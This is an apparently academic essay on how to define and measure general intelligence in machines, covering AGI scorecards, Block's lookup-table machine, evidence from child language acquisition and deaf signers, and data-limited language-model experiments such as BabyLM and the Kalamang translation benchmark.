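Each domain is worth 10 points. The researchers scored two OpenAI models, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
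| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage come from tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard colleagues discussed earlier in the week. Treating storage as a separate domain changes the total only modestly. If storage and retrieval shared one domain, GPT-5 would score 55 out of 90, or about 61%.

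Hendrycks and colleagues call using a very long context in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They object that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. Both are good objections on the outcome view. But they also ask whether a system has the underlying human abilities or gets by with compensating strategies, which is closer to a question about process. If a model with well-organised notes remembered everything a human colleague would, a strict supporter of the outcome view would have to give it full marks for memory.

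The equal weights are also open to dispute. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could gain nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total of 90% could hide a serious form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so that strengths can't make up for a zero. GPT-5's scores for working memory were 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combining the senses. Their ordinary average is about 44, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9. Such a measure is too harsh as a definition of intelligence, because a patient with anterograde amnesia would also score close to zero overall,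 although he can still talk and reason.

Henrich's argument creates a harder problem for any scale of this kind. A healthy woman from 10,000 years ago would score zero for reading and writing and lose most of the points for mathematics and general knowledge, although her brain was probably much like a modern one. Supporters of the outcome view can accept that she had less general ability than an educated adult today. If they instead say that she was just as intelligent, because she could have learned all of this in a modern school, they are judging her by what she could learn, as Chollet does.

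The *Nature* comment has no numerical scale. Chen and colleagues look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real depth within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like mind, because no individual human is perfect or masters everything. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

- *Turing-test level* means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
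- *Expert level* includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields.
- *Superhuman level* means revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded in February 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third. Models have since produced original results in mathematics, which strengthens the case for their broad ability.

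Daniel Story, a Daily Nous reader, noticed a tension in how the comment treats general intelligence. It begins with the common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the definition includes it. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their levels to non-physical tasks.

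### Block's table of conversations

The most serious objection to all these definitions comes from a machine that Block designed to have every conversational ability and no intelligence. He begins with all the exchanges that two people could type in an hour, which are enormous in number but finite because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers then finds and records every exchange in which one party always replies sensibly.

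When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can hold any hour-long conversation, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot, because rounding what the robot sees and hears to fine enough steps would make the number of possible inputs finite too.

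If Block is right, a correct definition of intelligence must specify what a system can do and also exclude at least one way of doing it. This is compatible with his verdict on the Martians, because excluding one kind of process does not mean requiring the human kind.

The example gives less support to the view that a system's history matters. Block notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. It fails because its processing is extremely simple. A machine that reasoned richly and flexibly would not fail for that reason, even if someone had assembled it complete yesterday.

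A test of learning would not expose the machine either. If the judge invented a word, explained it and asked for a sentence using it, the machine would give a sensible answer that the programmers had already recorded, as they had for every other exchange. Chollet's formula gives the machine a score of zero because the machine has the complete solution from the start, but an examiner who saw only its answers would think it had learned.

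### Whether the table could exist

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He suggests saving space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each remark. But the judge can still choose among 10^15 sentences at every turn, so the tree has 10^15 branches after one remark and 10^90 after six, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

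The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that a machine relying on stored conversations could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds. He explains in his summary, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), that he derived this limit from how much information space and time can hold and transmit, which he calculated using only the laws of physics.

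Block anticipated this reply and thinks it is irrelevant, because a definition of intelligence should hold in every case we can coherently describe, including physically impossible ones. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Maudlin agrees that the table's size doesn't matter to an argument about concepts.

Block's machine refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly. Sensible responses can still be good evidence of intelligence, because no lookup table that could exist in our universe would get through a long and varied conversation. If a system does get through one, an examiner can conclude that it must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Shieber therefore argues that a Turing test can reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions that critics demand.

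Another response is to write economy into the definition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed counting sensible responses as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential growth in the resources it needs. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson similarly stresses that a table's needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) expresses a related idea as a number. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each has an intelligence density of:

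log₂(*m*) / (*m* × *b*)

With entries of 100 bits, a table of a thousand entries scores about 0.0001, and one of a million scores about 0.0000002. Adding answers therefore moves the table's score closer to zero. Block replied to Dennett that this kind of amendment concedes Block's point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. He is right, but the condition is mild, and it doesn't restrict how the system learned.

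Real language models do not store whole conversations in a table, but they do memorise some of their training text, and they might answer from a mixture of stored fragments and shallow tricks. *Representation in large language models* uses multiplication to explain how looking up an answer differs from calculating it, since a table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network learned modular addition, the arithmetic people do with hours on a clock. The network first memorised the sums it saw in training, then developed a general method for calculating the answer, and finally discarded the memorised sums. This shows that training can take a network beyond memorisation, but not how often it does so in less tidy subjects.

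### Some learning, but not necessarily human learning

Someone convinced by Block might also require that a system's abilities be its own. Block thought that if engineers ever made an intelligent machine, they would presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. He wrote that the machine's intelligence would then be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own despite all the work her parents put into it.

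This requires only some learning, which is a much weaker demand than requiring a system to learn as humans do or to start without human knowledge. The Martians who learned a language overnight from a library would meet it. Pretraining can meet it too, because programmers don't write a language model's replies. Instead, training changes the model until it can answer sentences that nobody has typed before.

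One of Leiter's readers objected that people did write the training text, and that the intelligence belongs to them, not to the software that combines their work. By Block's own standard, this is true of some outputs but not others. When his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. A language model that repeats a joke from its training text is also giving an answer that a person already thought of, but one that proves a new theorem is not.

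The outcome view sets no conditions on how a system learns, but people who apply it still have to consider training data, because a memorised answer makes a system look more able than it is. Chollet's warning that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data therefore applies here too. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to reword their questions, or replace them with similar ones, and check whether the score drops.

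## What children bring to language and what they need from others

Language is the usual example of something people learn from scratch. Few parents could explain the grammar of their own language, yet almost every child speaks fluently by about age five. If experience alone is enough, children are the best evidence for the raw-experience view. If they also depend on innate expectations about language, or on people who already speak one, it is harder to disqualify a machine for needing similar help.

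### How children form questions

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the sentences they hear. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The standard example is the English yes-no question.

A speaker turns "The girl is asleep" into the question "Is the girl asleep?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence or to move the "is" in the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The girl who is on the sofa is asleep". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the girl who on the sofa is asleep?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main-clause "is" produces the correct question, but the speaker has to treat "the girl who is on the sofa" as a unit.

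The argument has four steps:

1. Children use the main-clause rule.
2. They could learn that the other rule is wrong only from questions that contain an extra verb of this kind.
3. They hear too few of these questions to learn from them.
4. They must therefore have an innate expectation that rules of grammar apply to phrases, not to the order of individual words.

*Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987) tested the first step. Children aged three to five asked a Jabba the Hutt doll questions, such as whether the boy who was watching Mickey Mouse was happy. Some children added an extra "is", a mistake that fits either rule, but none produced the kind of sentence that only the wrong rule allows.

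In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) disputed the third step. Chomsky had said that a person might go through much or all of life without hearing the relevant evidence. Pullum and Scholz pointed out that questions beginning with words like "where" can also provide it. They found three examples in one recorded session with a two-year-old called Nina, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

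Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. Hart and Risley (1995), in *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, had followed 42 families and calculated that a child in a family on welfare hears about 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of them, or 750,000, are questions. Pullum and Scholz assumed that 1% of these were of the relevant kind, which gives 7,500.

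Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that the session Pullum and Scholz had chosen contained more examples than any of Nina's other 55. Adults asked Nina 20,651 questions across all 56 sessions, and only 14 were relevant. A boy, Adam, heard four relevant questions out of 8,889. None of these 18 relevant questions was a yes-no question.

To judge whether children hear enough of the relevant questions to learn the rule from them, Legate and Yang looked at another rule that English-speaking children master at about three, that a sentence needs a subject. The best evidence for that rule comes from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a train coming", which make up about 1.2% of what children hear. The relevant questions make up about 0.03% of the sentences in Nina's recordings, or one-fortieth as much. Legate and Yang concluded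 that children's knowledge of the rule for questions is innate.

Their count is better than Pullum and Scholz's guess, but it doesn't restore Chomsky's claim. At Nina's rate, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by the age of three still hears about 750 relevant questions. Nobody knows whether 750 is enough. The comparison with "there" is valid only if both rules take the same amount of evidence to learn, and one may be easier.

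The second step, which Pullum and Scholz accepted for the sake of argument, is also open to doubt. Children have many other chances to notice that "the girl who is on the sofa" is a unit. Speakers replace the whole phrase with "she", for example, or use it to answer the question "Who is asleep?" A child who already thinks in such units may never consider a rule about the first "is".

A child, like every learner, needs a prior. Legate and Yang observe that simple questions also fit absurd rules, such as moving the verb whose position in the sentence is a prime number. The dispute is therefore about whether this prior is specific to language or part of a broader tendency to group things into parts and wholes. Pullum and Scholz took no position on this, arguing only that linguists had not yet proved that specific facts about grammar are innate.

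### What infants learn in two minutes

Before children can learn grammar, they have to find the words. Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant hears a nearly continuous stream of syllables. One clue is that syllables within a word follow each other more reliably than syllables on either side of a word boundary. In "pretty baby", "ty" often follows "pre", but almost any word can follow "ty".

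In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether infants can use this clue alone. They invented four three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", and had a speech synthesiser repeat them in random order for two minutes in a flat voice, without pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but after the last syllable of a word, any of three syllables was equally likely to come next.

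The researchers then played single items repeatedly and measured how long the infants kept looking towards the sound, since infants tend to attend longer to something new. In one experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. In a harder test, another 24 infants heard words and "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the start of another, as "kupado" would. The part-words had also occurred in the stream, but the infants still listened longer to them, for an average of 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for words.

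Part-words had occurred less often than words, so the infants might only have been counting how often they heard each sequence. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants track the probability of one syllable given the previous one.

The results show that infants can learn something useful about speech very quickly, without a teacher or a reward. But the experiments involve only four words, and finding words is much easier than learning to combine them. *Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017) reports dozens of confirmations with other senses, subjects and species. The mechanism is therefore probably not specific to language, but it can't be sufficient for language, because the other species that have it don't learn to talk.

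Statistical learning also needs a bias toward some patterns over others, because any set of data contains infinitely many possible patterns (Aslin and Newport, 2012). The infants tracked neighbouring syllables, although they could have tracked every seventh syllable or the pattern of vowels across a whole minute. Saffran and colleagues suggested that some of what looks like innate knowledge may come from innately biased learning.

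### How much speech children hear

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an upper limit of about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Hart and Risley extrapolated from short recordings to estimate that children of that age had heard 10 million words in families on welfare, 20 million in working-class families and 30 million in professional families.

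Recorders that children wear all day give similar totals. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, daily words from nearby adults ranged from about 4,000 to 34,000 and averaged 17,267. Three years at the average rate would be about 19 million words. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) uses Hart and Risley's hourly rate to estimate that children hear 10 million utterances by age five, or about 40 million words at four words per utterance. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) calculates a total of 32 million to 142 million words by age eighteen, depending on the hourly rate and the hours of attention.

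Most of the speech young children hear isn't addressed to them. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, analysed recordings of 69 children under three in five language groups, from Canada to Papua New Guinea. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* adds figures for the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru and cites earlier figures for two of the five groups.

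| Community | Speech to the child (minutes per hour) | Other speech nearby (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five language groups | 3.7 | 10.1 (speech to adults only) |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Tseltal Mayan, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 |

Bunce and colleagues note that one estimate of speech to young children among the Tsimane' of Bolivia is as low as half a minute per hour. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes 0.4 seconds per word and nine waking hours a day. On those assumptions, a Tsimane' child hears about 740,000 words of direct speech by age three, compared with about 5.4 million for the average child in Bunce and colleagues' sample.

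Children who are rarely spoken to still learn to talk. Bunce and colleagues cite studies of Tseltal and Rossel Island children, who reach the main milestones of language at roughly the usual ages, although vocabulary may depend more on being spoken to directly. These children can overhear a lot of conversation, so the studies don't show that a child could learn to talk without hearing others speak.

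### Children who had no language to copy

Some deaf children with hearing parents can't hear speech and have nobody around them who signs. They have people to communicate with but no language to copy, so they provide a natural test of what happens without one. Many of them invent gestures to use at home, which researchers call *home sign*.

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied such children since the 1970s. *Spontaneous Sign Systems Created by Deaf Children in Two Cultures* (Goldin-Meadow and Mylander, 1998) compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures into short sentences and tended to put them in a consistent order, with the thing acted on before the action. To talk about eating cheese, a child would point at the cheese and then make an eating gesture. Their mothers' gestures lacked the same consistent structure, so the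 children had added some order themselves, and had done so in similar ways in both countries.

Home sign is still far from a full language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes it as an intermediate stage and uses movement as an example. An event such as a ball rolling downhill has a manner (rolling) and a path (down). Spoken and signed languages usually have separate words for these, which people can reuse in other sentences. Turkish home signers expressed both in a single gesture for about half of such events and showed only the path for about another 35%. They rarely strung together separate signs for manner and path.

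A home signer's family also limits how far the gesture system can develop. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* points out that hearing relatives use the gestures only with the deaf person. It also found that a lifetime of watching other people was not enough for adult home signers to understand that someone can hold a false belief. Language may therefore be necessary for learning some things that seem to have little to do with grammar.

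According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school that opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils had 251 by 1983. The pupils had no sign language to learn, so they developed a shared one from the gestures they had used at home, and younger children learned it from them.

*Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) measured how Nicaraguan Sign Language changed. The researchers showed a cartoon to ten signers from each of three cohorts, defined by when they had joined the signing community. In the cartoon, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. The researchers recorded whether each signer expressed the rolling and the descent together or one after the other. They also analysed the gestures that ten hearing Nicaraguans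 made while describing the same event in Spanish.

The hearing speakers always combined manner and path in one gesture. Signers who had joined before 1984 usually did too, but sometimes separated them. Those who had joined later mostly used separate signs in sequence. The younger signers had therefore introduced a structure that hearing people's gestures lacked and older signers seldom used.

The oldest signers had used the language longest, so practice cannot explain the difference. Senghas and colleagues concluded that children naturally break events into parts and recombine them as they learn. The groups they studied were small, and the later signers also joined a larger community, so they may have been under more pressure to sign in ways strangers could understand. Still, the change took only about two decades, which supports Byrnes against the critic who thought that inventing a language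 would take centuries.

### Children who start late

Genie, a girl from California, is the best-known case of a child who started learning language late. Her father kept her confined, with almost no conversation, from before she was two until the authorities found her in 1970, when she was thirteen. Susan Curtiss, a linguist who worked with her for years, described her progress in *Genie* (1977). Genie learned many words and could combine them to express what she wanted, but she never mastered ordinary English grammar, including how to form questions.

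Her failure is weak evidence about timing, because she had also suffered severe abuse and malnutrition and may have had a disability from birth. Deaf people who first encounter a sign language late provide much better evidence, since many grew up in caring families.

*Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) compared deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language (ASL) at similar ages. Some were born deaf and had experienced little language before ASL, while others had learned spoken English before they lost their hearing. The second group was much better at ASL grammar. This suggests that early experience of any language, spoken or signed, prepares a child to learn others.

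*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in Britain. Among people who started learning British Sign Language before about age eight, those who started later were worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Starting age made no such difference among those who started after eight. Cormier and colleagues think the older group already had English as a first language and could build on it.

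A much larger study of age and grammar mostly concerns people who already had a first language. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, analysed the answers of 669,498 people to an online quiz on English grammar. They used a mathematical model to separate the effects of current age, age at first exposure and years of experience. In the model that fitted best, the ability to learn grammar stayed high until age 17.4 and then fell sharply. Because a grammar takes many years to learn, people still had to start by about age ten to twelve to become as accurate as native speakers.

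That is late compared with other proposals. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites one that puts the end of the sensitive period at age three and a half. Chen and Hartshorne (2021) enlarged the quiz sample to more than 1.1 million people and again found that the period ends in late adolescence. But van der Slik and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, analyzed the quiz data separately for each type of learner and found that a steady decline described some types better than a sudden drop.

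A drop at 17 need not come from the brain, either. Hartshorne and colleagues acknowledged that many people leave school, start work or move away from home at about that age. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, reanalysed two earlier datasets and found that the predicted age pattern did not hold reliably across languages. There is good evidence that starting earlier usually leads to better grammar, but not that a single cut-off applies to everyone. Waiting is much riskier for a first language, because a late learner has no other language to build on.

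### What the evidence means for the two views

Children can contribute structure of their own to a language, but no known child has created a complete one alone. The home signers needed a community to do so, and their language developed further when younger children learned it. People without a first language in childhood often never fully master a grammar. Some innate bias is very likely, since unrelated home signers arrive at similar patterns. It may be specific to language or reflect how people perceive events and try to communicate about them.

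The Nicaraguan case supports the raw-experience view's claim that a learner can go beyond imitation. The children could not have copied a grammar that did not yet exist, so a group of learners can start language again even when the chain of teachers is broken.

The evidence counts against requiring a single learner to build language by itself, because people cannot do this either. Turing's version, in which a child machine learns an existing language from people who speak it, is much closer to what children achieve. Even that version overrates language learning as a measure of generality, because a deaf adult who started learning language too late to master any grammar may still learn a trade, find her way around a city and raise a family.

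The evidence supports the outcome view's premise that people do not start from scratch. A fluent speaker learned with the help of inherited biases, other speakers and early exposure to language. If that help does not make her less intelligent, needing help cannot by itself disqualify a machine from general intelligence.

The cases weaken another argument that supporters of the outcome view sometimes make, that people are general mainly because their culture supplies general-purpose knowledge. Home signers receive very little of their culture's language but still produce an ordered system of their own. Their hearing relatives see the same gestures every day and don't turn them into a language, so some of the difference must come from the child.

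## Machines that learn language from little or unfamiliar input

Researchers may not deprive a child of language as an experiment, but they can limit a machine's language input as much as they like. They run two kinds of experiment that people often confuse. In one, a network starts with random parameters and trains on about as many words as a child hears. In the other, a pretrained model that already handles many languages receives a description of a new one and has to use it. The first is roughly like a toddler learning Finnish, and the second is like a linguist learning it from a textbook. Success in the second kind of experiment is therefore not evidence that a machine could succeed in the first.

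### How much more text a model gets

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The ratio is larger for recent models. DeepSeek trained the network behind R1-Zero on almost 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) estimate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that a child has heard about 50 million words by age five, when its grammar is close to an adult's. Frank's upper limit for a three-year-old is 40 million words.

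| Child's input | Words | DeepSeek's training words for each word the child hears |
|---|---|---|
| By age three (upper limit) | 40 million | about 280,000 |
| By age five | 50 million | about 225,000 |
| Upper limit for learning a language | 100 million | about 110,000 |

A child who heard ten million words a year would need more than a million years to hear as many words as some large language models are trained on. Leading AI companies seldom publish how much text they use to train their newest models, so the gap may now be even larger.

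The ratio exaggerates how much text a network needs to learn a language, because the network also learns chemistry, programming and dozens of other languages from the same text. Brenden Lake, who studies learning in children and machines, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. Researchers can find out how much they need by training them on less.

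### The BabyLM challenge

In BabyLM, an annual competition since 2023, researchers train language models on a limited amount of text. The limit is 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track, and entrants may choose their own text. The official 100-million-word collection for 2025 contained 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest was adult conversation.

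Networks are usually trained on the same text several times. Extra passes raised scores in 2024, so the organisers have since capped total exposure at ten times the word limit. Bazin and colleagues think that even this much repetition gives networks an advantage, because a child hears each sentence only once.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A network scores a point when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests check whether it can track the contents of boxes as people move things between them, or form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". The organisers also check whether a network's probabilities predict how long readers spend on each word, and whether it learns words in roughly the order that children do.

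GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trained simultaneously on predicting the next word and filling in words hidden in a passage. The organisers used it as the baseline for the following year. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat it overall. With 10 million words, the two best new models averaged 42.3 points across the tests, compared with 37.4 for the best version of GPT-BERT. One of them divides its work among specialised modules, while the other trains most on the words it predicts worst.

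Ideas borrowed from childhood have helped less. The most popular, starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, did not consistently raise scores. Adding pictures has not helped. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a larger model could act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the model being trained wrote endings to stories, and the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 37.6, barely above the track's baseline of 37.3 and well below the best networks trained only on text. These results give little support to the idea that richer experience makes language easier for a machine to learn, although captioned pictures and graded stories provide much less experience than acting in a world would.

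*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a track for networks that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. In the 10-million-word track, an AI system called Qiushi Engine led the public leaderboard of 8 September. Its best model averaged 42.25 on nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best model from any other group. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system did its own research, from reading the literature to designing and testing new training methods. In one of these methods, it restated passages more briefly and used the words saved for more material.

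Scores varied widely between abilities, which the average does not show. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared chose the grammatical sentence in 67% to 73% of BLiMP's pairs. On everyday physical knowledge, such as how to use a household object, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5.

Similar competitions now exist in other languages. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) drew 28 models from 18 teams. A French network described in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) learned from at most 100 million words. It scored 86% on sentence pairs in Quebec French, higher than the best English score then posted in BabyLM's multilingual track. The French and English tests contain different sentences, though, so the scores do not show that French is easier to learn.

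### How close these networks come to a child

Bazin and colleagues found best BLiMP scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults agree with the expected answer about 90% of the time. Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary points of grammar, then, a network trained on as many words as a child encounters comes fairly close to adult accuracy.

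The networks do much worse on the kind of sentence that Chomsky used to argue for innate grammar. The three-year-olds in Crain and Nakayama's study never moved the wrong "is" to the front of a question. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at telling correct questions from incorrect ones, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. In one of the experiments they review, networks trained on nearly 10 million words of conversation with children did not learn the main-clause rule.

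Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from language models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, but have not confirmed it either, since a different network might succeed. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) read the early BabyLM results more favourably, as showing that a network can learn robust generalisations from a human quantity of text, though not yet by a process that resembles a child's. The two assessments are compatible, because a network can learn the common patterns of English from this much text and still miss a rule that depends on rare sentences.

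A network can also predict everyday speech well without learning much grammar. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained separate networks on the speech around individual children and tested each network on the data from the other children. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern of successes and failures. At this scale, such counting can match or outperform GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI design that many BabyLM researchers use.

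Children also become faster learners, and these networks do not. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank modelled the vocabularies of 1,841 children, using reports from their parents, and expressed the change in learning speed as an exponent. It would equal 1 if a learner learned as much from each new hour of speech as from the last. The exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five groups of children, but stayed close to 1 in GPT-2 networks trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

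The children's acceleration may come partly from maturing memory and partly from using the words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports also depend on how well a child can pronounce a word, so the exponent probably overstates the change in learning itself. But pronunciation alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Learning words from a child's own view

BabyLM's networks learn from transcribed words, and most of them never see what the words refer to. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking hours in that period.

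Their model has one network for images and another for words. The image network first learned from the boy's video alone. The researchers then paired transcribed remarks with video frames from the same moment, and trained the model to represent a remark and a frame more similarly if they matched and less similarly if they didn't. If "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, the model gradually associates the word with the object.

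To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four images. It chose the right image 61.6% of the time when the images came from the boy's video, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects it had never seen, accuracy fell to about 35%. The experiment showed that a fairly general learning method can extract some word meanings from a small sample of one child's experience, but few of those meanings carried over well to new examples.

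One child's recordings might be unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on three children, using about 500 hours of video and automatic transcripts. Models learned words from all three sets of recordings, though not equally well. Adults often name things that are out of view or in a crowded scene, which makes learning harder. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, address this by building in a bias towards objects. Their model tracks candidate objects through the seconds around a remark and matches the remark to them.

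The largest experiment of this kind, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), separates learning to see from learning words. It used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time, but its image network had learned from 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose image networks had learned only from the children's video did far worse, even when the test pictures came from the same kind of video.

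Only about 10% of the remarks referred to something visible in the matching frame. When Frank and colleagues trained the best model on these alone, its accuracy rose to 88.8%. But they used a commercial AI model to find these remarks, and that model had already learned what the words meant. A child has to find them some other way, perhaps by following where the speaker looks or points.

The children also progressed differently from the models. By its first birthday a child has been awake for about 4,000 hours, more than all the video in the experiment, but it recognises few of the test words. In its second year it learns them much faster than the models do.

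### A new language from a single book

An adult who already speaks a language can learn another from a book, and a large pretrained model can attempt the same task. BabyLM's networks learn too little from their prompts to do so. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits needed for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

The best-known test comes from *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). It used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. A model received passages from a grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, then had to translate new sentences. The researchers scored each translation by how much its character sequences overlapped with those of a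 correct one. One of the researchers also learned Kalamang from the same materials, as a human comparison.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did. It looked as if a model could learn a language from a grammar book.

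In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which part of a Kalamang grammar book helped models translate the language. The book explains, for example, that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village", and it contains many Kalamang sentences with English translations, such as "He gathered the village people". When the researchers tested models with the explanations and the translated sentences separately, almost all the improvement in translation came from the translated sentences. A small conventional translation program trained on those sentences did about as well as a large model given the book.

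The models still learned to translate from a few hundred examples, which is efficient by the standards of machine translation. But the finding weakens the comparison with a linguist, who can apply a rule after reading it once. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

Kalamang has also become a less reliable test, because its grammar is free to read online and newer models may have been trained on it. An invented language avoids this problem. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (2025) introduced Camlang, which has its own grammar book and dictionary and a combination of features found in no known language. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 98% of a set of common-sense questions correctly in English but only 47% in Camlang, while people who had studied the same materials answered 87% correctly.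 Many of the models' correct answers came from looking up individual words and guessing the rest.

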